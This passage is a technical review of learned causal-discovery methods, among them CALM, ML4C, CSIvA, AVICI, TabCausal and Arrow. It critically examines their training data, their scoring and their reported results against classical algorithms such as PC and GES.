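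An agent can also influence the arrows without naming a cause, by recommending an algorithm. For a linear Gaussian pair, PC would leave the link undirected, while LiNGAM would return an arrow even though its assumptions fail. Zheng, Verma and colleagues deal with this by requiring the user to approve the choice after seeing the assumptions. This protects an experienced analyst fairly well, but the platform is meant especially for people without training in causal methods, who are the least able to tell when a recommendation is wrong.

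## Can a model learn causal direction from independence tests and local scores?

Researchers can train a smaller model specifically to interpret statistics, instead of asking a chatbot to do it. The idea began with two-column tables. Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference*, treated each table as one training example, with the causal direction as its label. They described the shape of the scatter plot with about 3,000 numbers, each the average of a random wave function over the rows, and fed these to a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. Because few real pairs have known answers, they trained on 10,000 simulated ones, each built from a random cause, a random smooth curve and Gaussian noise. They also included a copy of each pair with the columns swapped and the label reversed. The forest picked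 the accepted direction for 82 per cent of 82 Tübingen pairs. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes this approach as replacing assumptions about identifiability with assumptions about learnability. In practice, the simulator builds in assumptions about the data, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues had tuned it to produce data resembling the unlabelled Tübingen pairs. They note that training cannot help with a linear Gaussian pair, because both labels are equally likely whatever the data look like.

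Most entrants to the 2013 cause-effect pairs challenge chose their statistics by hand. The organisers supplied 12,081 training pairs and 4,050 test pairs, about 18 per cent of them real, according to Kalainathan, Goudet and colleagues in *Discriminant Learning Machines*. Some pairs were unrelated or shared a hidden cause, and the score was the average of two AUROCs, one for each causal direction. The winning entry generated up to 20,000 features and scored 0.820. Fonollosa (2016), in *Conditional distribution variability measures for causality detection*, reached the same score after the deadline with only 43 features and gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. In that paper, 21 standard features, including mutual information and an independence test, scored 0.742. Adding eight measures of how much the distribution of Y changes shape from one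 value of X to the next raised this to 0.789. The reasoning is that if X causes Y, the scatter of Y should look similar at every value of X.

### From a table to a graph with CALM

*CALM* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to tables with many columns. CALM stands for "causal analysis language model", but the model doesn't process text or variable names. It takes a list of statistics about two variables and predicts whether the first causes the second. Unlike the chatbots in the previous section, it therefore cannot rely on written knowledge about the variables.

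CALM first rescales every column of the table to run from 0 to 1. It then creates one row of statistics for each pair of variables, with one variable in the role of cause and the other in the role of effect. Fan and colleagues list 33 entries per row:

| Type of entry | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher-z tests | 4 | Linear dependence, with a variant for missing values |
| HSIC and KCI tests | 5 | Dependence of any shape |
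| Mutual information | 2 | Strength of dependence, plain and conditional |
| Additive-noise test | 1 | Whether the effect looks like a function of the cause plus independent noise |
| Linearity tests | 8 | Whether a straight line fits the relationship |
| BIC scores | 5 | Fit of the proposed arrow, under different penalties |
| Cross-validated likelihoods | 4 | Fit on rows held back from the estimate |
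| Degenerate Gaussian scores | 2 | Fit when some variables are discrete |
| Data types | 2 | Whether each variable is discrete or continuous |

Some entries repeat a test result as a yes or no. Before classifying, CALM discards pairs that appear independent and treats them as non-causal.

The remaining rows go to a small Mamba neural network, which, unlike a transformer, processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. Each new item affects how much of the old summary the network keeps and how much it adds. In CALM, the sequence is the 33 entries in one row. The network has four layers, represents each entry with 64 numbers, and averages over the entries to produce a confidence that the arrow exists.

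Mamba is well suited to text, which is ordered, but the entries in a row of statistics have no natural order. Fan and colleagues add a convolution layer to deal with this. However, a convolution combines neighbouring entries, so its result still depends on which statistics are listed side by side.

CALM draws an arrow for every row that the network classifies as causal. If it has drawn arrows both from X to Y and from Y to X, it keeps the one with the higher confidence. It then removes the lowest-confidence arrow from each loop until no loops remain. For example, if it has drawn X→Y with confidence 0.95, Y→Z with 0.90 and Z→X with 0.60, it deletes Z→X. The result is always a fully directed graph, even where PC or GES would leave a link undirected because the data cannot determine its direction.

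### Training and reported results

Fan and colleagues trained CALM on five simulated datasets and ten real biological ones. Each simulated dataset has 1,500 rows, 50 variables and 100 causal relationships. One is linear with Gaussian noise, three mix continuous and discrete variables, and one uses nonlinear functions such as sines and powers. The real data include clinical records on kidney disease, sepsis and ovarian cancer, as well as single-cell measurements. Fan and colleagues added as many non-causal pairs as causal ones to balance the training set.

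The simulations therefore provided 500 arrows with known directions, or about 1,000 training rows including the non-causal pairs. Fan and colleagues do not say how many came from the real datasets. For comparison, entrants to the pairs challenge had 12,081 labelled pairs, which they could double by swapping columns.

The main test used 20 new simulated datasets, each with 1,500 rows, 90 variables and 180 arrows. A third of the arrows were linear, a third nonlinear and a third of mixed type. CALM's average accuracy was above 91 per cent, compared with about 69 per cent for PC, 63 per cent for GES and 50 per cent for FCI, a relative of PC that allows for hidden confounders. Each method's results varied little across the datasets.

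### What 91 per cent could mean

Fan and colleagues do not define accuracy, and the definition matters because very few of the possible arrows are real. Ninety variables form 90 × 89 = 8,010 ordered pairs, of which only 180, or 2.2 per cent, are arrows in the true graph. A method that always predicts "no arrow" would therefore be 97.8 per cent accurate. If CALM had classified 91 per cent of the ordered pairs correctly, it would have made about 720 mistakes, four times as many as an empty graph.

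Fan and colleagues seem to use "accuracy" to mean recall, since the caption of their results chart refers to the number of true causal relationships predicted. They probably did not use the definition above, because PC's 69 per cent would then amount to almost 2,500 mistakes, and PC rarely draws nearly that many false arrows in a graph this sparse.

A recall of 91 per cent corresponds to about 164 of the 180 arrows. How good the graph is then depends on the false-positive rate, the share of the 7,830 non-arrows that CALM wrongly draws:

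| False-positive rate | False arrows | Precision | Directed-edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 392 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 78 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, which would be respectable in many classification tasks, seven out of ten arrows in CALM's graph would be wrong. Fan and colleagues say they also evaluated precision, but their text reports only accuracy.

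CALM's initial filter should lower the false-positive rate, but it may not be enough. Many pairs of variables in a connected graph are related without a direct link, for instance through a shared cause. If a fifth of the non-arrows passed the filter and the network accepted a quarter of those, the overall false-positive rate would be 5 per cent.

The balanced training set adds to this problem. Half of its rows are causal, so a row that warrants 90 per cent confidence has evidence nine to one in its favour. In the test, only 1 in 44.5 of all ordered pairs is an arrow, so the same evidence warrants only about 17 per cent confidence. The filter improves these odds by removing many non-arrows, but Fan and colleagues do not describe any adjustment for the remaining difference.

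*The Illusion of Generalization* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) found a similar problem when it re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model for predicting columns in tables, on 165 datasets. On yes-or-no and categorical questions, the model's median improvement over always choosing the most common answer was close to zero.

### Does CALM learn direction?

A high recall would also mean less if a reversed arrow counted as found. Fan and colleagues don't explain how they scored reversed arrows, or the undirected links that PC and GES return. If they counted every undirected link as a miss, they penalized the two algorithms for leaving a link's direction undetermined.

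At least 11 of CALM's 33 entries contain no information about which variable is the cause, because they are symmetric. *From dependency to causality* (Bontempi and Flauder, 2014) distinguishes symmetric measures, which stay the same when two variables trade places, from asymmetric ones, which can change. Correlation, mutual information and the independence tests are all symmetric.

For a linear Gaussian pair, the BIC scores and the additive-noise test also can't distinguish the two directions, because both fit equally well. CALM will still draw an arrow if the network accepts either row, but the arrow's direction can only reflect chance or a quirk of the training data.

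This makes the reported 91 per cent hard to explain if it counts direction. Suppose CALM found all 180 links and directed every nonlinear and mixed one correctly. If the 60 linear arrows connect jointly Gaussian variables, and each row describes only its own pair, CALM would have to guess those directions and would get about 30 right, averaging 150 out of 180, or 83 per cent. The reported figure is higher, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. The scoring may have ignored direction. The linear relationships may share variables with the nonlinear ones, which would make the data non-Gaussian and could reveal the direction. The simulated data may also contain an unintended clue to the direction.

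In a table with many columns, other variables can provide evidence about the causal direction between two variables. Bontempi and Flauder designed a classifier, D2C, that uses this evidence. Suppose X causes Z, and Z has another cause, W, that is unrelated to X. Z is then a collider, so holding it fixed makes X and W dependent. Suppose also that V causes X and affects Z only through X. Holding X fixed then makes Z and V independent. So with one variable of the pair held fixed, the other is dependent on the fixed variable's other causes only if the fixed variable is the effect.

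D2C can't use this difference directly, because it would already have to know which neighbours are causes. Bontempi and Flauder instead calculate such measures for all the neighbours together and train a classifier to learn how the distribution of the measures differs between cause and effect. In their experiments, D2C was competitive with existing methods and often better.

As Fan and colleagues describe them, CALM's rows contain no comparable information about neighbours. The conditional mutual information in each row is between the proposed cause and effect, so it stays the same when the two are swapped. Fan and colleagues also do not specify which variables the conditional tests hold fixed.

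Fan and colleagues' choice of non-causal examples may be an even bigger obstacle to learning direction. They derived these examples from the p-values of conditional independence tests, apparently by choosing pairs that looked independent, and do not mention including true arrows in reverse. By contrast, Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained their classifier on every pair in both orders, so it had to learn direction to succeed.

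If the training set contained no examples of arrows from effect to cause, a network could do well in training just by detecting dependence, and training would not penalize it for accepting a reversed arrow. CALM might still assign lower confidence to a reversed arrow if its statistics look unusual, but training would not reward it for doing so.

The training examples also fit poorly with the filter. When CALM analyses a new table, it removes the pairs that look independent and passes the rest to the network. The network then has to separate directly causal pairs from pairs that are related for other reasons, such as a common cause or an intermediate variable. If the non-causal training examples all looked independent, training did little to prepare the network for this harder task.

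### Labels, simulators and baselines

The ten real datasets have no known causal graphs, so Fan and colleagues had to decide which relationships to label as causal. They labeled a relationship causal only if it passed a Fisher-z test, PC, FCI and GES all identified it, and published literature supported it. These conditions probably exclude many false relationships, but they also make the labels partly circular, because the Fisher-z result helps determine the label and is also one of the inputs CALM uses to predict it.

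The conditions also limit what CALM can learn from real data. If Y is the square of X, and X is distributed symmetrically around zero, their correlation is zero and the Fisher-z test will usually miss the relationship. CALM's kernel-based tests can detect it, but real examples are unlikely to enter the training set. CALM therefore learns from real cases on which the older algorithms already agree, although Fan and colleagues designed it to overcome their weaknesses.

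The literature check provides independent but fairly weak evidence. After the algorithms proposed each relationship, Fan and colleagues looked for publications that supported it. They do not describe a search for contrary evidence, or a rule for separating papers that demonstrate causation from those that report only a correlation.

The simulated labels avoid this circularity because the simulator determines the true graph. But the training and test datasets come from the same set of simulators, and both have exactly two arrows per variable. Success on the test therefore shows that CALM can handle new tables from the simulators used in training. The close agreement between the 20 test datasets adds little evidence, since they were all generated the same way.

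Training on data like the test data can raise scores substantially, as the pairs challenge showed. Its organisers tested three leading entries on 3,648 new pairs from a simulator of gene networks. Kalainathan and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.87 for Fonollosa's entry, 0.81 for the winner and 0.60 for the third-placed entry. After training on half of the new pairs, all three scored at least 0.98 on the other half. CALM also trained on data like its test data, which gave it an advantage over PC, GES and FCI, which do not learn from examples.

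Kalainathan and colleagues also warn that some clues let a classifier predict the label without causal reasoning. For example, if the categorical variable is the cause in every training pair with one categorical and one numerical variable, a classifier can learn that rule and apply it where it does not hold. CALM faces this risk because its inputs include data types. Three of its five simulated training sets mix discrete and continuous variables, and Fan and colleagues do not report how often each type was the cause.

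Part of CALM's lead over PC may also come from better independence tests instead of a better way of combining their results. CALM's inputs include two tests that can detect nonlinear dependence. PC needs an independence test too, and the usual one, Fisher-z, is a poor choice when a third of the relationships are nonlinear. Fan and colleagues ran PC, GES and FCI in Tetrad, a standard software package, but do not report which tests or scores they chose. Running PC with one of CALM's two tests would help to separate the two explanations.

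Fan and colleagues do not compare CALM with a simpler classifier that uses the same 33 entries. Fonollosa's results suggest that gradient boosting would be a strong candidate, and the comparison would also show whether Mamba contributes anything. They also do not remove groups of entries to find out which ones matter. Without such tests, the results do not rule out that most of CALM's performance comes from a few ordinary statistics.

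The caption of the main results chart calls the model DeepCEF instead of CALM. *DeepCEF* is the title of a preprint about a closely related system, which also combines local scores, independence tests and variable attributes and trains on simulations and ten real datasets, but uses an ordinary deep neural network as its classifier. The caption may just contain an old name, or the chart may show the other system's results. In either case, a direct comparison of the two systems should have been easy and would have shown whether replacing the ordinary network with Mamba improved anything.

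Fan and colleagues posted their paper in October 2025 and had not revised it by February 2026. They link to a public code repository, which may clear up some of the questions about scoring and training examples that the paper leaves open.

### Liver enzymes as causes

Fan and colleagues also applied CALM to a table of 615 people, some with hepatitis C and some blood donors. The target variable ranges from healthy donors through chronic hepatitis to liver fibrosis and cirrhosis. CALM identified age, albumin, bilirubin and two liver enzymes, ALT and AST, as causes of the disease's progression.

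This direction is almost certainly wrong for the enzymes. Damaged liver cells release ALT and AST into the blood, which is why doctors use them as signs of liver damage. Lowering the enzyme levels would not repair the liver. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the enzymes are indicators of damage and do not cause the infection, but still describe them as "implicated" in its progression. Albumin and bilirubin have a similar problem, since the liver produces albumin and clears bilirubin, so a failing liver changes the levels of both.

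Age is a more plausible cause, but its direction is obvious without analysis, because liver disease cannot change a person's age. The dataset has no accepted causal graph to score the result against, and Fan and colleagues do not report what PC or GES would have found. The example shows that CALM can select variables related to liver disease, but ordinary correlations could do that too. Direction is the one question on which a causal method should improve on correlations, and the enzyme results are evidence against CALM's ability to determine it.

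### The case for learning how to combine tests

CALM's basic design is still reasonable. No single test works for all kinds of data, and an analyst often has to choose one before knowing what the relationships look like. For example, a classifier can learn to rely on Fisher-z when the relationship is linear and on a kernel-based test when it is not. CALM can also analyse tables of any width, because it evaluates one pair of variables at a time. It was trained on tables with 50 variables and tested on tables with 90.

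Even symmetric statistics can help such a system, because they can indicate how far to trust the asymmetric ones. *Identification of Bivariate Causal Directionality Based on Anticipated Asymmetric Geometries* (2026) reports a method that chose the wrong direction for 24 of 102 cause-effect pairs. A second classifier used only symmetric statistics to predict which answers were wrong. Excluding three pairs on this basis raised the weighted accuracy by about 6 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the second classifier apparently learned from errors on the same pairs it screened.

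Dai, Ding and colleagues' *ML4C* (2021) provides better evidence for learned combinations. It treats PC as a very simple classifier. When X and Y are both linked to T but not to each other, PC's rule for colliders has one yes-or-no input, which is whether the set that separated X and Y includes T. A variant called Majority-PC finds all the separating sets and declares a collider if no more than half of them include T. Suppose T is a collider and only one of five separating sets includes it. Majority-PC gives the right answer, but PC gives the wrong one if it finds that set first.

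Dai and colleagues replace these rules with ML4C, a classifier trained on simulated data, and prove that its answers become correct as the amount of data grows. Its inputs describe the conditional dependencies among X, T, Y and their neighbours, which is the kind of evidence that CALM's rows seem to lack. On benchmark networks with more than 1,000 variables, ML4C reached an F1 above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the best competing method. However, it receives the skeleton as an input, so these scores do not measure how well it would do if it also had to find the links. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) treats both finding links and detecting colliders as classification tasks.

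ML4C also differs from CALM in what it predicts. Dai and colleagues prove that no classifier can beat random guessing on the direction of an arrow that the data do not identify. ML4C therefore predicts only whether T is a collider, which independence tests can establish, and then applies PC's orientation rules. Any link whose direction is still unknown stays undirected.

Predicting each arrow separately can produce a graph that the data rule out. Suppose the tests show that X and Y are independent once Z is held fixed, and that the chain X→Z→Y, the reverse chain and the fork X←Z→Y are equally likely. The arrow X→Z appears in one of the three graphs, and so does Y→Z. A method that chose each direction independently with these probabilities would draw the collider X→Z←Y one time in nine, although the tests have excluded it. *Learning Identifiable Structures Helps Avoid Bias in DNN-Based Supervised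 Causal Learning* shows that neural networks that predict each arrow independently have a systematic bias that neither more data nor a larger network can remove. CALM also decides each pair separately, and afterwards it checks the whole graph only for loops. It would not catch this mistake, because a collider contains no loop.

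## How does a transformer turn a whole table into a causal graph?

CALM and ML4C use statistics that their designers chose. A transformer can instead take every cell of the table as input and learn which features of the data to use. Two models established this approach. *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke, Chiappa and colleagues, 2022) introduced CSIvA, and *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (Lorch, Sussex and colleagues, 2022) introduced AVICI. *TabCausal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept most of AVICI's architecture but trained its model on much more varied simulations.

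### From cells to arrows

TabCausal receives two numbers for each cell in a table, the value and a flag that is 1 if somebody set the value from outside and 0 otherwise. For example, a table might have 1,000 rows and 10 columns, with 800 observational rows and 200 rows that each come from an intervention on one variable. Each of those 200 rows has one flag equal to 1, while all the flags in the observational rows are 0.

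The flags can settle questions that observational data leave open, such as the direction of a linear Gaussian pair. In rows where an experimenter has set X, Y still varies with X if X causes Y, but not if Y causes X. Ke and colleagues cite a proof that unlimited data from single-variable interventions identify the whole graph.

The same linear formula turns each cell's two numbers into a vector of 128 numbers, so the table becomes a grid of 1,000 × 10 vectors. The network then updates the vectors by *attention*, in which each vector takes in a weighted average of the vectors in its group. The network computes the weights from the vectors, so a cell can draw more on some cells than on others.

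TabCausal alternates between attention within rows and attention within columns. First, the ten cells in each row exchange information, which can relate a patient's blood pressure to that patient's age. Then the 1,000 cells in each column do the same, which can show how blood pressure varies across patients. The two steps together take about 10 million comparisons between cells, compared with 100 million if every cell attended to every other.

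The correlation coefficient shows why a network needs both steps. Calculating it means multiplying two standardised values in each row, then averaging the products over all rows. The first step can combine two values from the same row, and the second can average the results over rows. The network is not programmed to calculate correlations and may calculate something quite different, but repeating the two steps, as TabCausal does eight times, lets it build up quantities of this kind.

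The network then removes the row dimension by *max-pooling*. For each column, it keeps the largest value across all rows in each of the 128 positions. This leaves ten vectors, one for each variable.

Comparing these vectors directly would not reveal direction, because the similarity of X to Y equals the similarity of Y to X. TabCausal therefore multiplies each variable's vector by two learned matrices. The results are a "parent" vector u, which describes the variable as a possible cause, and a "child" vector v, which describes it as a possible effect. The probability of an arrow from variable i to variable j is

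P(i→j) = σ(e^τ · cos(uᵢ, vⱼ) + b)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts τ and b, which start at 2 and −1. At these values, a cosine of 0.5 gives a probability of about 0.94, and a cosine of 0 gives about 0.27. Ten variables have 90 ordered pairs, so the model outputs 90 probabilities. The predicted graph contains the arrows whose probability exceeds a threshold.

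### Why column order should not matter

The order of the columns in a table is usually arbitrary. If somebody swaps the first and third columns, a model should predict the same graph with the two labels swapped. Lorch and colleagues call this property *permutation equivariance*. They also require *permutation invariance* for the rows, meaning that shuffling the rows should not change the prediction.

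AVICI has both properties by design. It applies the same weights to every cell, includes no information about a cell's position, and takes a maximum over the rows, which does not depend on their order. This also lets one trained network accept tables of any size.

Without this design, a network could learn to predict arrows from earlier columns to later ones without using the numbers, if the simulator always listed causes before their effects. Some chatbots similarly listed each column as a cause of the next.

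CSIvA lacks the same guarantee because it attaches a position code to each column and processes each column's values with a separate small network. Ke and colleagues shuffle the variables during training, so their positions contain no information about causal order, but CSIvA still has to learn to ignore the positions.

### Learning from simulated tables

To make a training example, a simulator chooses the numbers of variables and rows and draws a random graph without loops. It then assigns an equation and a noise distribution to each variable and computes the values in causal order, starting with the variables that have no causes. For some tables it also simulates interventions, replacing a chosen variable's equation and letting the change spread to the variables it affects.

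Because the simulator knows the graph, it can label every ordered pair. The label Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the graph has an arrow from i to j and 0 if it does not. Training then minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, averaged over the d(d − 1) ordered pairs:

Loss = −1/(d(d − 1)) · Σ [Aᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ + (1 − Aᵢⱼ) log(1 − Pᵢⱼ)]

A true arrow adds 0.11 to the sum if it gets a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gets 0.1. After each batch of tables, the training algorithm changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

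When several graphs could have produced a table, the loss is lowest if P(i→j) equals the share of those graphs that contain the arrow, with each graph weighted by how often the simulator would produce the table from it. Lorch and colleagues therefore derive their training objective as an approximation to Bayesian inference, with the simulator supplying the prior.

The simulator determines what the network learns about unidentifiable cases. If it generates linear Gaussian pairs symmetrically, the best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each direction. If the variable with the smaller variance is the cause in 80 per cent of otherwise similar simulated pairs, the best prediction is 0.8 for that direction. That prediction is correct for the simulator but could be badly wrong for a real table, where the variances may depend on the choice of units. Li and colleagues acknowledge the general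 point and do not claim that TabCausal can find a unique graph for every observational table.

### The two models from 2022

CSIvA and AVICI differ most in how they produce the graph. AVICI predicts all the arrows at once, with essentially the same formula as TabCausal. CSIvA fills in the matrix of arrows one entry at a time, and each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. If it has already predicted X→Z, it can give Y→Z a lower probability to avoid a collider that the data rule out.

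The disadvantage is that a graph with 80 variables takes 6,400 consecutive predictions. Ke and colleagues also found that the network had trouble learning from this task alone, so they added a second task, in which the network predicts each variable's parents and children directly from the variable's summary vector.

CSIvA, trained only on simulations with random graphs, made 3, 5 and 10 errors on data sampled from three published networks, Asia, Sachs and Child respectively. The best competing results were 4, 9 and 14 errors, and an empty graph would have had 8, 17 and 25. The tests included interventions, which some competing methods could not use. Montagna and colleagues later examined whether CSIvA's predictions are consistent with the theoretical limits on identifiability.

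Lorch and colleagues trained AVICI on data generated from linear equations, smooth nonlinear functions and a simulator of gene networks. They also tested it on data unlike its training data, for example by replacing Gaussian noise with the heavier-tailed Cauchy and Laplace distributions. They report that it outperformed existing algorithms, and that only AVICI could infer plausible graphs from noisy gene-expression data.

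Neither model rules out loops, though Ke and colleagues found none when they checked graphs with up to 20 variables. AVICI's training can include a penalty on the largest absolute eigenvalue of the probability matrix, which is zero only when the arrows with positive probability form no loop. For two variables, the eigenvalue is √(ab), where a and b are the probabilities of the two directions. If the pair is linear Gaussian, the correct probabilities are a = b = 0.5. The eigenvalue is then 0.5, so the penalty pushes the network to choose a direction that the data do not support.

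### Broader training in TabCausal

Li and colleagues omitted the penalty and focused on the training data. Their main simulator draws several kinds of graph, including random graphs, graphs with a few highly connected hubs and graphs shaped like staged workflows. Its equations include linear functions, polynomials, thresholds and neural networks, and the noise can multiply the signal instead of adding to it. The tables have 2 to 100 variables and up to 600 observational rows, and about half also have up to 200 interventional rows. Training took about 20 days on two consumer graphics cards.

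To test how much this variety helped, they trained the same network on a narrower simulator with mostly linear and smooth functions. Its F1 was 0.659, compared with 0.882 when trained on the full simulator. AVICI, TabCausal's predecessor, averages about 0.70 on what appears to be the same test suite, so the narrowly trained network was no better. This suggests that the training data account for most of TabCausal's improvement.

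But the broader simulator also resembles the test suite more closely. One family of test data uses rapidly varying functions and another uses multiplicative noise, both with the same parameter ranges as some of the training data. The experiment shows that including such systems in training helps, but it doesn't show how much more varied training helps with systems that were left out.

### TabCausal's results

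Li and colleagues tested TabCausal in four settings. The first is the main suite, which has seven families of simulated data with 5, 10 or 20 variables. The second is 100 simulated scenarios with named variables, such as a backlog of permit applications, although TabCausal receives only the numbers. The third uses public tables with accepted causal graphs, and the fourth uses simulators with graph types, functions and noise that were absent from training.

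In the table below, GIES is a version of GES that can also use interventions, and is the same as GES without them. DAGMA is a successor to NOTEARS with a different formula for ruling out loops. The random control is a deliberately weak method that runs regressions with the variables in a random order.

| Test data | TabCausal, observational F1 | Best other method | Random control | TabCausal, F1 with interventions | Best other method |
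|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main synthetic suite | 0.811 | 0.717 (DAGMA) | 0.240 | 0.952 | 0.844 (AVICI) |
| Named scenarios | 0.681 | 0.698 (GIES) | 0.206 | 0.971 | 0.943 (AVICI) |
| Public tables | 0.32 | 0.29 (GIES) | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.29 (GIES) |
| Held-out simulators | 0.42 | 0.41 (GIES) | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.58 (GIES) |

Results on the main suite differ widely between types of data, which the average does not show. The next table gives observational F1, averaged over the three graph sizes.

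| Type of data | TabCausal | AVICI | DAGMA | GES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth nonlinear functions | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Rapidly varying functions | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Linear, Gaussian noise | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| The same, with hub or block graphs | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Multiplicative noise | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
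| Neural-network equations | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

AVICI's results for linear data show how much training matters. LiNGAM, which relies on non-Gaussian noise to find causal direction, scored 0.99 on the linear non-Gaussian family. AVICI scored lower there than on Gaussian data, even though the non-Gaussian noise provides an extra clue about direction. Lorch and colleagues describe training with Gaussian noise, so AVICI probably never learned to use that clue. TabCausal has almost the same architecture, but its training included non-Gaussian noise, and it scored 0.96.

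DAGMA's lead on linear Gaussian data may come from the variances, which tend to grow from causes to effects in these simulations. Methods related to NOTEARS, such as DAGMA, can benefit from that pattern. DAGMA's F1 was only 0.276 on the named scenarios, where many columns are squashed into a fixed range.

Each method had five minutes per graph. Almost all finished in time on the main suite and the named scenarios, so the limit explains little of TabCausal's lead there. The clear exception is DCDI, a neural method that normally takes several hours. Li and colleagues scored the graph it had reached after five minutes, so its observational F1 of 0.276 is weak evidence of how well it would do with enough time. The limit matters more in the tests with 50 to 300 variables, where the comparison leaves out several methods that did not finish.

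On the named scenarios, the difference of 0.017 between GES and TabCausal is small compared with the variation between scenarios. TabCausal made fewer structural errors, averaging an SHD of 6.1 against 7.3. The scoring adds more uncertainty, because when PC or GES left a link undirected, Li and colleagues pointed it from the earlier column to the later one. This rule is right about half the time if the columns are randomly ordered, but it would favour PC and GES if the scenarios tend to list causes first.

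The named scenarios are also closer to TabCausal's training data than they may seem. A language model filled in their details from human-written templates, and a simulator then generated the numbers. Many of the equations use threshold, sigmoid or similar functions that also appear in the training data.

The public tables provide evidence from outside the simulators, but there are only 13 of them. On observational data, TabCausal had the highest F1, 0.32, but the random control scored 0.24, higher than PC, LiNGAM, NOTEARS and AVICI. LiNGAM had the best SHD, 24 against 29 for TabCausal, despite an F1 of only 0.13. TabCausal's lead in F1 was larger on the seven tables that include interventions.

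The held-out simulators provide 900 graphs with observational data and another 900 with interventions. On the observational data, every method tested on both suites, except the random control, had a lower F1 than on the main suite, so these data are probably harder. But TabCausal's lead also shrank, from 0.21 to 0.01 over GES on observational data and from 0.17 to 0.02 over GIES with interventions. With other kinds of intervention, such as changing several variables in the same row, TabCausal remained slightly ahead.

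This pattern suggests that much of TabCausal's advantage on the main suite comes from similarity between its training and test data, a problem that *CausalArena* (2026) raises for pretrained models in general. The results for the public tables and the held-out simulators omit DAGMA, the runner-up on the observational part of the main suite.

The number of variables is another limit. Li and colleagues checked how often the variables with the most similar internal vectors were direct neighbours in the true graph. The share fell from 100 per cent with 5 variables to 38 per cent with 100. Some of this decline is inevitable, because a larger graph has more variables that could be mistaken for neighbours. Li and colleagues conclude that TabCausal is reliable up to about 20 variables, if the table has at least five rows per variable and the graph is fairly sparse.

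### Arrow's split into links and order

TabCausal can predict X→Y, Y→Z and Z→X together, and somebody then has to remove the loop. Thompson, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Arrow*, avoid this by splitting the graph into two parts. For each pair of variables, their model predicts the probability ν that a link exists, without a direction. It also gives every variable a score s, and variables with higher scores come earlier in the causal order. The probability of an arrow is

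P(i→j) = νᵢⱼ · σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Suppose X and Y have a link probability of 0.9, and X has a score of 2 and Y a score of 1. The 0.9 then splits into about 0.66 for X→Y and 0.24 for Y→X. To draw the graph, Arrow keeps the links with a probability above 0.5 and points each one from the higher score to the lower. The graph can't contain loops, because a variable in a loop would need a higher score than itself.

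The split also limits the uncertainty that Arrow can express. A single set of scores cannot favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, although a mixture of loop-free graphs can. In that case, training finds the closest approximation that the scores allow.

Like CALM, Arrow can still produce a collider that the data exclude. In the earlier example, the chain X→Z→Y, its reverse and the fork X←Z→Y are equally likely, so Z comes before X in two of the three graphs, and before Y in two. Arrow can match these odds by giving Z twice the weight of X or Y. Its most probable graph is then the fork, which is a reasonable choice. But under its formula for random orders, variables are picked one at a time in proportion to their weights, so Z comes last one time in six, which produces the excluded collider X→Z←Y.

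Arrow also assigns a direction to every link it keeps. For a linear Gaussian pair, a trivial difference between the scores is enough to determine that direction. The probabilities would show this uncertainty, but the final graph does not. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that a graph without loops may still be causally wrong.

Arrow's network processes the table in a similar way to TabCausal's, with one change that saves computation. It condenses each column into 16 summary vectors instead of comparing every row with every other row. A column of 1,000 values then needs 16,000 comparisons instead of a million.

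Thompson and colleagues trained Arrow on more than 100 million simulated tables with 100 to 2,000 rows and 2 to 100 variables, and used each table only once. Half of the tables were generated with linear equations and the rest with small neural networks, with normal, uniform or beta-distributed noise. The simulator rescales each variable to the same variance right after generating it, so the network cannot learn to infer causal order from growing variances. Arrow accepts only observational data.

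### Arrow's results

On new tables from its own simulator, Arrow generally scored better than three other pretrained models and two optimisation methods, DAGMA and SDCD. It also did well when Thompson and colleagues changed the graphs, functions and noise together, though the change in functions hurt its performance most.

They also used four published networks and the real Sachs protein measurements, with 100 rows per table. The last column gives Arrow's SHD divided by that of an empty graph, so a value above 1 means Arrow did worse than a graph with no arrows.

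| Data | Variables | Arrow F1 | Best other F1 | Arrow SHD relative to empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOLI70 | 46 | 0.56 | 0.49 (DAGMA) | 0.59 |
| MAGIC-NIAB | 44 | 0.08 | 0.15 (SDCD) | 0.98 |
| MAGIC-IRRI | 64 | 0.14 | 0.17 (SDCD) | 0.92 |
| ARTH150 | 107 | 0.37 | 0.37 (DAGMA) | 0.78 |
| Sachs | 11 | 0.27 | 0.27 (AVICI) | 1.06 |

Of the methods tested, Arrow had the lowest SHD on all five networks. But on the two MAGIC networks it was barely better than an empty graph, and on Sachs every method was worse than an empty graph. A hundred rows is very little for networks of this size, so these results may understate what Arrow could do with more data.

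Another test used six independently designed simulators of linear Gaussian data. Arrow had the highest F1 on one of them. SEA, a pretrained model whose input includes the results of older algorithms, had the highest F1 on three others.

Arrow's clearest advantage is speed. It took about 0.01 seconds per table on the published networks, while DAGMA took between 2 and 18 seconds. This difference matters much more to someone with thousands of tables than to a scientist with one.

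Thompson and colleagues did not include PC, GES or LiNGAM in their comparisons. Omitting GES matters because GES performed nearly as well as TabCausal on the held-out simulators and slightly better on the named scenarios. TabCausal and Arrow have not been compared directly, because Arrow's weights were not public when Li and colleagues ran their experiments.

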